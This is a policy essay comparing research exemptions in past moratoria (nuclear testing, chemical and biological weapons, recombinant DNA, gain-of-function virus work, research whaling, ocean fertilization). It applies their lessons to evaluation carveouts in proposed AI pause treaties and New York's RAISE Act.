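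Critics doubt that old data and simulation are enough. Mark Schneider, an analyst who wants the United States to resume testing, compares stewardship to putting aircraft into service without ever flying them. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, replies that nobody ever tested nuclear weapons often enough to measure their reliability statistically. He writes that most tests used devices that differed from the weapons in service, and experts had to judge what the results implied. Since then, computers have become about ten million times more powerful, and scientists have explained why their calculations of past tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy.

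Miller is a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and helped create stewardship, so he has a stake in its reputation. But he has changed his mind since 1992, when he told Congress that it would be imprudent to accept further limits on testing. He now thinks tests are not currently needed.

Miller's defence is strongest for weapons that resemble those already tested. He says the approach remains valid while changes stay close to the old test data and the margins are large enough. Most of the work so far has refurbished existing warheads, and he compares the results to a restored 1980s Chevrolet. The laboratories are only beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from anything tested. No single method of simulation can yet reproduce the whole test record, and Miller thinks the main risk at the laboratories is that people will become overconfident in their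 knowledge.

Replacement also favours countries that tested a lot before the ban, because a country with a large archive of test data and good computers gives up less than its rivals do. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons* (2001) gives totals of 715 tests for the Soviet Union, 210 for France, and 45 each for Britain and China. France carried out six more tests between September 1995 and January 1996 to prepare its laboratories to maintain weapons without explosions. Some analysts oppose new US tests partly because they could lead Russia and China to resume their own and catch up.

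### The problem with peaceful explosions

By early 1996 China was the main obstacle to a ban on all nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up peaceful nuclear explosions, which might one day help its economy. The United States had ended its programme of such explosions in 1977 and the Soviet Union had followed in 1989, after finding few if any economic benefits.

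The difficulty was that a nuclear device for moving earth is essentially the same as a bomb. India had described its 1974 nuclear explosion as peaceful, and few governments wanted a treaty that would let others do likewise. China proposed to reserve peaceful explosions for the recognised nuclear powers, with strict approval and international monitoring. India responded with an amendment that would have included any country that had already conducted one, including India.

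Iran suggested a compromise under which a country could apply to carry out a nuclear explosion in exceptional circumstances, but four-fifths of the treaty's members would have to agree. Several governments liked the idea because they expected that no application would ever succeed. Campaigners pointed out that even failed applications could do harm, because the exemption would protect the research behind them. An applicant would have to show that its explosion had no military benefit, and laboratories could set up design teams to work on that problem for years.

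Canada and China eventually found a formula that allowed China to back down. The treaty bans peaceful explosions, but any member may ask a review conference to consider permitting them. Both that conference and a later amendment conference must agree by consensus. Since any one country can block permission at either stage, no laboratory can plausibly claim to be preparing for a permitted explosion.

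### Where nuclear testing stands in 2026

The comprehensive test ban has not entered into force. It had 178 ratifications in August 2025, but 44 named countries must all ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications were missing. The nine countries included the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The United States last conducted an explosive nuclear test in 1992.

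In October 2025 President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said this did not mean huge explosions in the open air. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that he named China and Russia as the standard to match. In March another official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full underground explosions (The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*).

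The US complains that its rivals cheat with tests too small for others to detect. Yeaw said that seismic data from Kazakhstan showed a Chinese explosion on 22 June 2020, probably muffled by a large underground cavity. China called the allegations "outright lies", and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The head of the treaty's monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with a weapons test, but that its network can only detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The State Department has also concluded that Russia has conducted supercritical tests since 1996, a finding quoted in *Proceedings* (2025), a journal of the National Institute for Public Policy.

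A zero limit on nuclear test yields is simple to state, but outsiders cannot fully verify it with distant sensors. A 500-tonne cap would have been easier to verify but would have let countries work on new designs. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a US experiment with ordinary explosives that should help the country recognise muffled nuclear tests.

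### The chemical convention's allowances

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its Schedule 1 lists the agents of greatest concern, including nerve agents and mustard gas. These chemicals have few commercial uses, but researchers need some of them to test protective equipment and detectors, and a few have medical uses.

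Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, permits Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. The types and quantities must be limited to what those purposes justify, and a country may never hold more than one tonne in total for them or acquire more than one tonne in a year. A country that needs only 50 kg therefore may not hold a tonne.

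Most production must take place at a "single small-scale facility" in each country. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines may not be set up to run continuously, which makes it hard to switch the plant to mass production. The annex allows production of smaller amounts elsewhere.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declaration and routine inspection |
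|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | National one-tonne ceiling | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No |

The rules are strictest for protective work, because testing a defence against a nerve agent is closer to weapons work than developing a drug is. Protective work may take place only at the single small-scale facility and one other, and it does not qualify for the 100-gram exception.

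A country must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it starts work, with its exact location and a detailed technical description. Each year the country reports what the facility made, used and stored, and forecasts the next year's production at least 90 days before that year begins. Inspectors visit and may monitor the site with instruments. At the single small-scale facility, they check mainly that the declared quantities are correct and that the total stays within one tonne. At the other declared facilities, they also check that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals. How often they visit depends on the risk posed by the chemicals and the work.

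A country may transfer the chemicals only to another member, which may not pass them on to a third country. Both members must normally give 30 days' notice. In 1999, members relaxed this rule for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 mg of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. These shipments now require notice only by the time of transfer.

The one-tonne ceiling makes sense as a safeguard against chemical warfare. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the convention, and one tonne would be of little use to an army by comparison. The ceiling gives much less protection against an assassin or a terrorist, who could kill with a tiny fraction of that amount. Protection against them depends more on who can enter the laboratory and how it stores its chemicals.

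The cap also covers only chemicals on the list. In 2019 the convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents, which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, the year before. Guidance from the OPCW (2020), the organisation that carries out the convention, applied the existing declaration rules to the new entries. The members had to recognise the danger and agree on the additions before the existing limits applied, but they did not need to devise new ones.

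### Judging biological research by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets no numerical limit equivalent to the one-tonne ceiling. Article I forbids countries to develop, produce or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A numerical limit would mean less for microbes than for chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large amount of a microbe from a small sample. The convention also has no inspectorate, so a government that doubts another's stated purpose has no routine way to check it.

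The New York Times exposed this weakness on 4 September 2001, when it reported on three secret US biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well the original might work. Pentagon researchers had built a small germ-production plant from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and had made only harmless organisms in it. The Pentagon also planned to create a genetically modified form of anthrax to see whether the US vaccine protected against it.

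US officials said the projects were defensive and therefore legal. Their argument was reasonable, because nobody can design a defence against a weapon without some idea of what it can do. But Article I separately bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes, and critics argued that a copied bomblet was a weapon regardless of why the CIA had built it. They also asked how Washington would react if another country did such work secretly and called it defence. The timing was poor, since in July the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections.

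An assessor can sometimes answer a question without creating the full danger, as with the harmless organisms in the plant. The anthrax project could not, because its question was about the dangerous strain itself. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they train a copy of a model to show the worst it could do. A defensive purpose does not make the resulting model less dangerous to hold.

### What each method needs

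Replacing tests requires past data that still applies. Evaluators with detailed results and saved versions of an AI model could learn more about it during a pause without new training. Their conclusions would be less reliable for a successor unlike anything in their records, a problem that forecasts from smaller models already have. A developer that expected a pause might also rush to train one last model for its data, much as France ran its final nuclear tests to collect data.

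A cap needs a quantity that inspectors can measure and that rises with the danger. The weight of a nerve agent stockpile meets both conditions fairly well. Training compute meets the first condition better than the second, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of compute.

A rule that depends on the purpose of the work needs evidence that outsiders can examine, such as records, access to the site and limits on what the work may produce. Other governments were offered none of these for the 2001 projects. The proposals to allow peaceful nuclear explosions failed even though monitoring was offered, because the permitted device would still have been a bomb.

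## Issuing research permits: recombinant DNA, dangerous viruses, whaling and ocean experiments

Some moratoria ban an activity but exempt research projects that are individually approved. Whoever approves them needs a way to tell genuine research from the banned activity under another name. Scientists and governments have tried this with genetic engineering, dangerous viruses, whaling and attempts to alter the ocean, each time with a different approver and a different test.

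### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers usually put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and let the bacteria multiply. The group worried about what would happen if bacteria carrying a toxin gene or DNA from a cancer virus escaped from a laboratory. They acknowledged that they had little data on whether the danger was real, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

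Their halt was voluntary, and they wanted an international meeting to decide what should follow it. Scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most experiments could resume in laboratories whose containment measures matched the estimated danger. Researchers would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments. Philippe Kourilsky, who attended, later asked how anyone could identify the hazards without doing experiments and accepting some risk.

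In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned this approach into guidelines. They banned some experiments, including those with known infectious agents and those using more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA known to make a harmful product. Other work needed physical containment, graded from P1 (ordinary laboratory practice) to P4, and often biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH decided what to allow, with advice from a committee made up mostly of scientists.

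The agency could enforce its guidelines only on research it paid for. Other federal agencies adopted them. Congress never extended them to private companies, but many companies submitted their projects voluntarily. Critics doubted that even universities would comply. A Harvard biologist quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) pointed out that every level of containment required insect control, but the biologist's own 50-year-old building was full of ants that nobody could get rid of.

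### Measuring the danger with a mouse virus

The guidelines graded containment by estimated risk, but nobody had measured the risk. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH planned to measure it with polyoma, a virus that causes cancer in mice and has no known link to human disease. They would insert polyoma DNA into *E. coli* and test whether the bacteria could infect animals. The experiment required making the kind of organism that the 1974 appeal had warned about.

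Polyoma was a good choice because the researchers could detect an infection in mice, and an escape would probably not have harmed people. AI evaluators could do something similar by training a model in a harmless skill that resembles a dangerous one, though the result would be useful only to the extent that the two skills are alike.

In May 1977, lawyers for an infant in Frederick, Maryland, asked a federal court to stop the experiment, which was planned for the nearby Fort Detrick laboratory. They argued that even a tiny quantity of the organisms would threaten life and health if it escaped, and that the government's own guidelines prohibited the experiment. The American Society for Microbiology denied that the guidelines prohibited it and told the court that they were already stricter than necessary. NIH agreed to wait until it had finished an environmental impact statement, which took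 until late November.

In *Mack v. Califano*, Judge Smith (1978) let the experiment go ahead. Staff would work at P4, the highest level of containment. They would change clothes on entering and leaving, handle all recombinant material in sealed cabinets, and sterilise it before taking it out. The bacteria needed chemicals that do not occur in nature, so they would die if they escaped. Smith found no substantial risk to people or the environment. But he explained that a court could only check whether NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences, so his ruling is better evidence that the agency had considered the risk than that it had estimated it correctly.

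A team that included Rowe and Martin also measured how infectious polyoma DNA is without the bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. A typical infective dose was still no more than a thousandth of a microgram. Animals that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected.

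This result was reassuring about people who might swallow escaped bacteria, but less so about accidents that put DNA straight into the body, such as a cut from broken glass. It also covered only one mouse virus, so it could not settle the question for every other virus.

Critics also objected to NIH being in charge. It wrote the guidelines, paid for much of the research they restricted, and employed the scientists testing the hazard. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) identified Rowe as a member of the NIH advisory committee and quoted his summary of what the research meant to young geneticists: "You're dead if you don't do it." In Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, a group of politically radical scientists argued that publications, appointments and prestige could make researchers see the benefits and risks differently from most working people. These concerns gave sceptics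 a reason to discount the measurements, though they don't show that the measurements were wrong.

The experiments probably didn't change many experts' minds. By October 1977, while the lawsuit was still holding up the work at Fort Detrick, some of the scientists who had asked for the original halt thought they had overestimated the danger. Specialists in infectious disease had told them that the weakened *E. coli* could not turn into a pathogen, or even live in the human gut. NIH substantially revised its guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. A permit system that can be loosened quickly is useful when the original fears prove exaggerated, but NIH could loosen its rules partly because researchers had run hundreds of other recombinant DNA experiments in the meantime without apparent harm.

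People often cite the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA as a model for an AI pause. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary on the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, credits the meeting with helping to keep research from getting ahead of the understanding of its risks. But it adds that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, even though scientific rivals may be able to. In 1974 nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA, whereas AI companies already earn billions from the models whose development a pause would restrict.

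### Dangerous viruses and the emergency exception

In 2012 two research groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu scientists then voluntarily halted H5N1 research for a year, as Akst describes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Scientists do them partly to learn which changes would make a natural virus more dangerous, but the experiments themselves create dangerous viruses.

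In October 2014, the US government paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through respiratory droplets. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The pause followed accidents in the government's own laboratories, including one that exposed staff to anthrax. According to HHS, the US health department, NIH initially identified 18 projects that fitted the description.

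Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, scientists could continue to test naturally occurring viruses unless they could reasonably expect the tests to make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. The equivalent in an AI pause would be to allow inference but not further training. Both rules forbid some of the most informative work.

It also matters whether the test is what researchers intend or what they can foresee. The Congressional Research Service described the pause as covering projects intended to make a virus more dangerous, but NIH asked what researchers could reasonably anticipate. A scientist might adapt a virus to mice in order to test a vaccine, while foreseeing that the adapted virus may spread more easily. A rule about intent would allow that project, whereas NIH's rule would stop it. Foreseeability is the safer test for an AI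 moratorium, because an inspector can't easily disprove what a company says it intended.

The head of a federal funding agency could make an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", and NIH later let some of the projects resume. The condition was strict about urgency, which most research lacks, but it did not cover whether the experiment was well designed, whether a safer method would answer the question, or what should happen to the modified virus afterwards. The agency that decided on the exception was also the one that had chosen to fund the work.

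The pause covered only federal money, so privately funded laboratories could carry on. NIH encouraged researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily, and it continued to accept applications for gain-of-function projects during the pause.

Officials used the pause to assess the risks and benefits of the research as a whole. They commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which used published studies, records of laboratory accidents and models of how outbreaks spread, so it needed no new gain-of-function experiments. Researchers can use this method to estimate how often viruses escape and how far a virus with given properties would spread, but not to discover which mutations would give a virus those properties, which some of the paused projects were trying to find out. An AI regulator who relied on past incidents and simulated attacks would face the same limit with a new model.

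The assessment and the new policy took much longer than planned. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015, but NIH (2017) did not lift the pause until 19 December 2017. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, so each delay in writing the policy prolonged the pause.

The new policy required a detailed justification before a risky project could receive federal money. The Scientist's *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* reports that Francis Collins, then director of NIH, said only a very few places with the highest level of containment could do such research. But in May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote replacement rules.

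### Whaling for research

The International Whaling Commission, which manages whaling under a 1946 convention, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Article VIII of the convention already let any member government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever restrictions the government "thinks fit". The commission's Scientific Committee reviews and comments on proposed permits but cannot refuse them. The convention also allows whalers to process and sell the meat from whales killed under these permits.

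Japan dropped its formal objection to the whaling moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. It first proposed to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It then removed sperm whales from the plan and set a target of 300 minkes, which it later raised to about 400. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

In November 2005 Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of the earlier one. Its annual targets were 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling. In *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), the International Court of Justice found for Australia by twelve votes to four.

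Australia had proposed a strict definition of science that required achievable aims important for managing whales, appropriate methods (including killing only where nothing else would work), peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The court rejected this definition because the criteria described good research rather than what the treaty meant by research. It also refused to write its own definition or to judge whether Japan's questions were important. Instead, it asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

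JARPA II passed the first part, since the court accepted that its activities were broadly scientific. It failed the second.

| What the court examined | What it found in JARPA II |
|---|---|
| Decision to use lethal methods | Justified for some data, but no sign that Japan had studied whether other methods could replace part of the catch |
| Scale of killing | About double the earlier target for minkes, plus two more species, for largely similar aims |
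| Choice of sample sizes | Little explanation; samples of fin and humpback whales too small by Japan's own calculations |
| Targets compared with catches | A large gap in most seasons, and no change to the targets |
| Time frame | No end date |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives |
| Cooperation with related research | Little |

The comparison of targets with catches was especially damaging. Japan killed 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in each of the next several, and only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks. Yet it said the programme could still produce meaningful results. Either about 100 minkes were enough, and Japan had no scientific reason to authorise 850, or the research needed 850 and could not succeed with 100. Japan revised neither its targets nor its objectives,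 although a government following the science would have revised one or the other.

The test has the advantage of not requiring proof of a bad motive. The court said that selling meat did not by itself make the whaling unscientific, and that officials could have reasons besides research for supporting the programme. But the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra whales to fund the research.

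The same reasoning would work for AI evaluations. If a company sold access to a model it had trained under an evaluation exemption, an inspector could ask whether the tests required a model of that size, whether the company had tried testing an existing one, and whether it had published anything. The inspector would not need to show that the company had planned the sale from the start.

The court's remedy came late. Australia filed its case more than four years after JARPA II began, and the ruling took almost four more. By then the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two published papers. Prior review had not helped much either. The court found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had submitted its plan to the Scientific Committee as the rules required, but this had not stopped Japan from issuing permits for a programme that did not qualify.

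The ruling was also limited. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits for JARPA II, but Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, points out that the order did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future research whaling. Japan sent whalers back to the Antarctic in 2015 under a new, smaller research programme. In 2019 it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where the moratorium no longer bound it.

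### Small experiments that may affect the climate

Some scientists and companies want to slow climate change by altering natural systems, which is known as geoengineering. One proposal is to fertilise the ocean with iron so that plankton bloom and absorb carbon dioxide. If enough dead plankton sinks, the carbon may stay in the deep sea. The blooms may also use up oxygen, produce toxins or take nutrients that marine life elsewhere needs.

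In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted a decision against any climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, until there is enough scientific evidence to justify it and governments have considered the risks. The decision, reproduced in the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, exempts small-scale studies in a controlled setting if researchers need specific scientific data and have first thoroughly assessed the possible effects.

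The decision does not define how small a study must be or what counts as a controlled setting. It also only invites governments to "consider the guidance", so it is much weaker than a ban. The Umweltbundesamt (2019), Germany's environment agency, reads the decision as also covering privately funded research, but thinks the smallest experiments usually fall outside it because they do not affect biodiversity.

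When the convention's secretariat asked governments what they had done to carry out the decision, only Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia replied. According to *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), by the campaign group ETC Group, members reaffirmed the moratorium that year and urged governments to implement it. Governments still needed urging after 14 years, which suggests that many had done little.

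The members of two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention and the London Protocol, have developed more detailed rules. In 2008 they agreed that they should not allow ocean fertilization except for legitimate scientific research. Their *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010) explains how to recognise such research.

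Under this framework, a government first checks whether a proposal has "proper scientific attributes". Applicants must state their hypotheses, methods and scale, and explain why other methods could not reasonably answer the question. Nobody may profit directly from the experiment or its results, although contractors may charge for their services and a patent may earn money later. The proposal must be peer reviewed, and applicants must commit to publishing their results and releasing their data by a stated time.

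The applicants then prepare an environmental assessment, in which they describe the site, how much material they will add and where it is likely to go. They predict the effects on marine life, estimate how likely and how serious any harm would be, and explain how they will monitor it. The government should seek the consent of every country whose waters the experiment might affect. If it approves the project, the permission covers only a defined area and period. The government can change or revoke the permission if monitoring shows that the predictions were wrong.

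These rules would have exposed much of what was wrong with JARPA II before it began. Japan would have had to justify the programme's methods and scale in advance, and could not have planned to fund it by selling the whales it caught.

Under IMO's *Assessment Framework*, a guide from the UN shipping agency that administers the treaties, experiments of any size should go through the whole process, although small ones need less information. A country that exempted small experiments would be acting inconsistently with the framework. The chemical weapons convention, by contrast, exempts the smallest research laboratories from routine inspection. Assessing every experiment prevents a company from splitting a large project into pieces that each fall below a size limit, but it is a heavy burden on a scientist who wants to add a little iron to a small patch of sea.

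The framework has not stopped people who ignore it. In 2012 a project off the Canadian coast put 120 tons of iron sulphate into the Pacific. Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean Fertilization* (2021), a briefing from a campaign that opposes such work, calls it the largest release of its kind. Canadian environmental officers investigated and the project ended only after the iron had been released and an international outcry had followed.

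A Korean government institute followed a more cautious route. It planned a series of trials near the Antarctic Peninsula, which *Ocean iron fertilization experiments* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2018) discusses alongside earlier ones. Geoengineering Monitor's *Ocean Fertilisation* reports that the plans failed to gain approval at a London Convention meeting in 2017, and that there is no evidence that the later, smaller versions took place. A permit system that delays careful researchers but does not deter careless ones may limit what is learned without reducing harm.

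Members tried to give the rules legal force in 2013 by adopting an amendment to the London Protocol. It would ban listed types of marine geoengineering, except for approved research. Only ocean fertilization is listed so far. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* names nine countries that had accepted the amendment by 2025, too few to bring it into force. Members have agreed to keep applying the 2008 and 2010 resolutions until it takes effect.

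The line between research and business has become harder to draw. The *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, cites a count of more than 50 start-ups working on using the ocean to remove carbon dioxide. Some were already selling carbon credits for methods that scientists had not yet shown to work. One company had secured a 49-year lease on 500 square kilometres of sea off Antigua to test robots that sink seaweed.

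OSPAR also warns that trials under separate national permits may in practice belong to a single global project. Each government then assesses only a small experiment, and nobody assesses the whole project. An AI developer could similarly divide a large model-training programme into several "evaluations" in different countries.

### Choosing a permit-giver and a test

The people who granted permission often had a reason to want the research. NIH funded recombinant DNA work and employed the scientists who measured its dangers, American agency heads could make exceptions for projects they had already chosen to fund, and Japan gave permits to an institute that carried out its own policy. The London framework reduces this problem by requiring peer review and the consent of affected countries, but it leaves the final decision with governments. In an AI pause, the same problem would arise if a developer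 approved its own tests, or if a government approved tests by national companies it hoped would win.

The timing of the decision also matters more for AI than it did for whales. The court protected the surviving whales by revoking Japan's permits. If a court revoked a training run's permit after the run had finished, the developer would already have the model and might have used it. The London framework's advance questions are therefore a better starting point for an evaluation exemption than a later review of whether the work was reasonable. A later review is still useful because reviewers can compare what the evaluators did with what they promised, and refuse the next permit if the two don't match.

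| Moratorium | Who gives the permit | Criterion | Size limit | Review | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 guidelines | NIH | Containment matches the estimated risk | 10 litres of culture if the product is harmful | NIH's advisory committee | The agency also funded and tested the work; companies were exempt |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | Head of the federal funding agency | Urgent need for public health or national security | None | The agency head's own judgment | Private funding escaped; the pause ran about two years over |
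| Commercial whaling | The whalers' own government | Research purposes; reasonable design, according to the court | Set by the same government | Scientific Committee can only comment; court ruled later | About 3,600 minke whales killed before the ruling |
| Geoengineering, 2010 biodiversity decision | Each government | Controlled setting and a need for specific data | "Small scale", without a definition | Prior assessment of effects | Guidance only; few governments reported |
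| Ocean fertilization, 2010 London framework | Governments involved in the project | Scientific merit, no direct profit, minimal environmental harm | None; every experiment needs assessment | Peer review, consultation and monitoring | The 2012 release went ahead; the binding version is not in force |

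## Writing the evaluation exemption into an AI pause

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is one of the fullest legal texts for an AI pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They offer the text as an illustration and call its numbers guesses, but it is specific enough to test against real evaluations.

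### What the MIRI draft restricts

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not inference. The limits depend on how much computation a run uses and on whether it creates a new model or changes an existing one.

| Computation in one run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training an existing model |
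|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The agreement has a lower cap on post-training mainly because of models that predate it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using those models but can stop them from making large modifications. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, the chips would reach the post-training cap in about ten weeks.

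A developer that needs approval must give an international technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on a list that the body maintains. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a company could not excuse itself afterwards by saying that it had only been testing.

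### The exception for safety evaluations

Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carveout may permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight. It may also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

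Safety evaluations fit oddly in that list because a large training run for one may produce the kind of general-purpose model that the agreement bans, whereas a run for a driving system produces a model that drives, which is not the danger the agreement addresses. The exception matters only when evaluators want to train a model, since a limit on training doesn't stop them from running existing ones. Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in their paper that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as its creation. An exception with no upper limit is hard to reconcile with that argument.

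The wording also leaves unclear whether the exception overrides the ban on post-training. That ban starts at 10²³ FLOP, but the exception mentions only runs above 10²⁴ and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If an evaluator retrained an existing model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, one paragraph would ban the run, while a carveout could give it a presumption of approval. The drafters probably meant a carveout to override the post-training ban too, and the text should say so. It is also unclear whether the director-general must find a safety evaluation safe, since "deemed safe" may apply only to the "other activities" at the end of the list.

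*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, released with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits as the MIRI draft and almost the same exception, but different people decide when to grant it. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body grants a carveout, and any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may veto it. Under the book's treaty, a carveout needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. With everyone voting, ten votes would be enough, so a carveout could pass even if the United States and China both voted no.

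The two drafts also have different defaults when nobody responds. A carveout under the MIRI draft stands unless a council member objects, while one under the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fails unless the council votes for it. The defaults are reversed for ordinary runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which need written approval under the MIRI draft but are approved under the book's treaty if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days. The agency can extend that period, but an overworked agency could still approve a run that nobody had examined.

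The two-member veto would prevent a government from quietly exempting its own companies. But it would also let China or the United States block the other's evaluations for commercial or political reasons, or let the two trade approvals. The 15-member vote is harder for a few governments to control, though some of the members would be countries with no experience of frontier models.

Neither draft defines "safety evaluation". The term could cover a test of what a model can do, a test of how it tends to behave, or a trial of a safeguard. The exceptions do not require applicants to show that they could not answer their question with an existing model. Neither draft states what must happen to the trained model afterwards or when an exception ends. Both drafts leave many details to annexes, as treaties normally do, but here the annexes would determine whether the ban held.

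PauseAI proposes no exception for training. Its international agency would have to approve training runs above a suggested size of one billion parameters, as well as deployments. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed". Evaluations of the new model can't provide that guarantee, because they come after training. PauseAI accepts this, saying that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems.

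A rule without exceptions gives companies no exemption to abuse, but it can accidentally block useful tests. PauseAI's text does not specify whether fine-tuning an existing model counts as a new training run. If fine-tuning counts, the one-billion-parameter threshold would mean that developers need approval to fine-tune almost any frontier model, even for an hour.

### How New York rewrote its exemption

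New York's legislators have already rewritten an evaluation exemption twice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mainly requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It does not pause development. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, as close to California's law on frontier AI. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

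The exemption is part of the definition of "deploy". Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, so the definition determines whether they can show the model to testers before publishing the report.

| Version | What counts as deploying | What the exemption covers |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest bill | Using a model, or making it foreseeably available to others | What is "reasonably necessary" for training, developing or evaluating |
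| Act signed in December 2025 | The same | Training, developing or evaluating, including evaluation of other frontier models |
| Amended act | Making a model available to a third party | Access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" that model |

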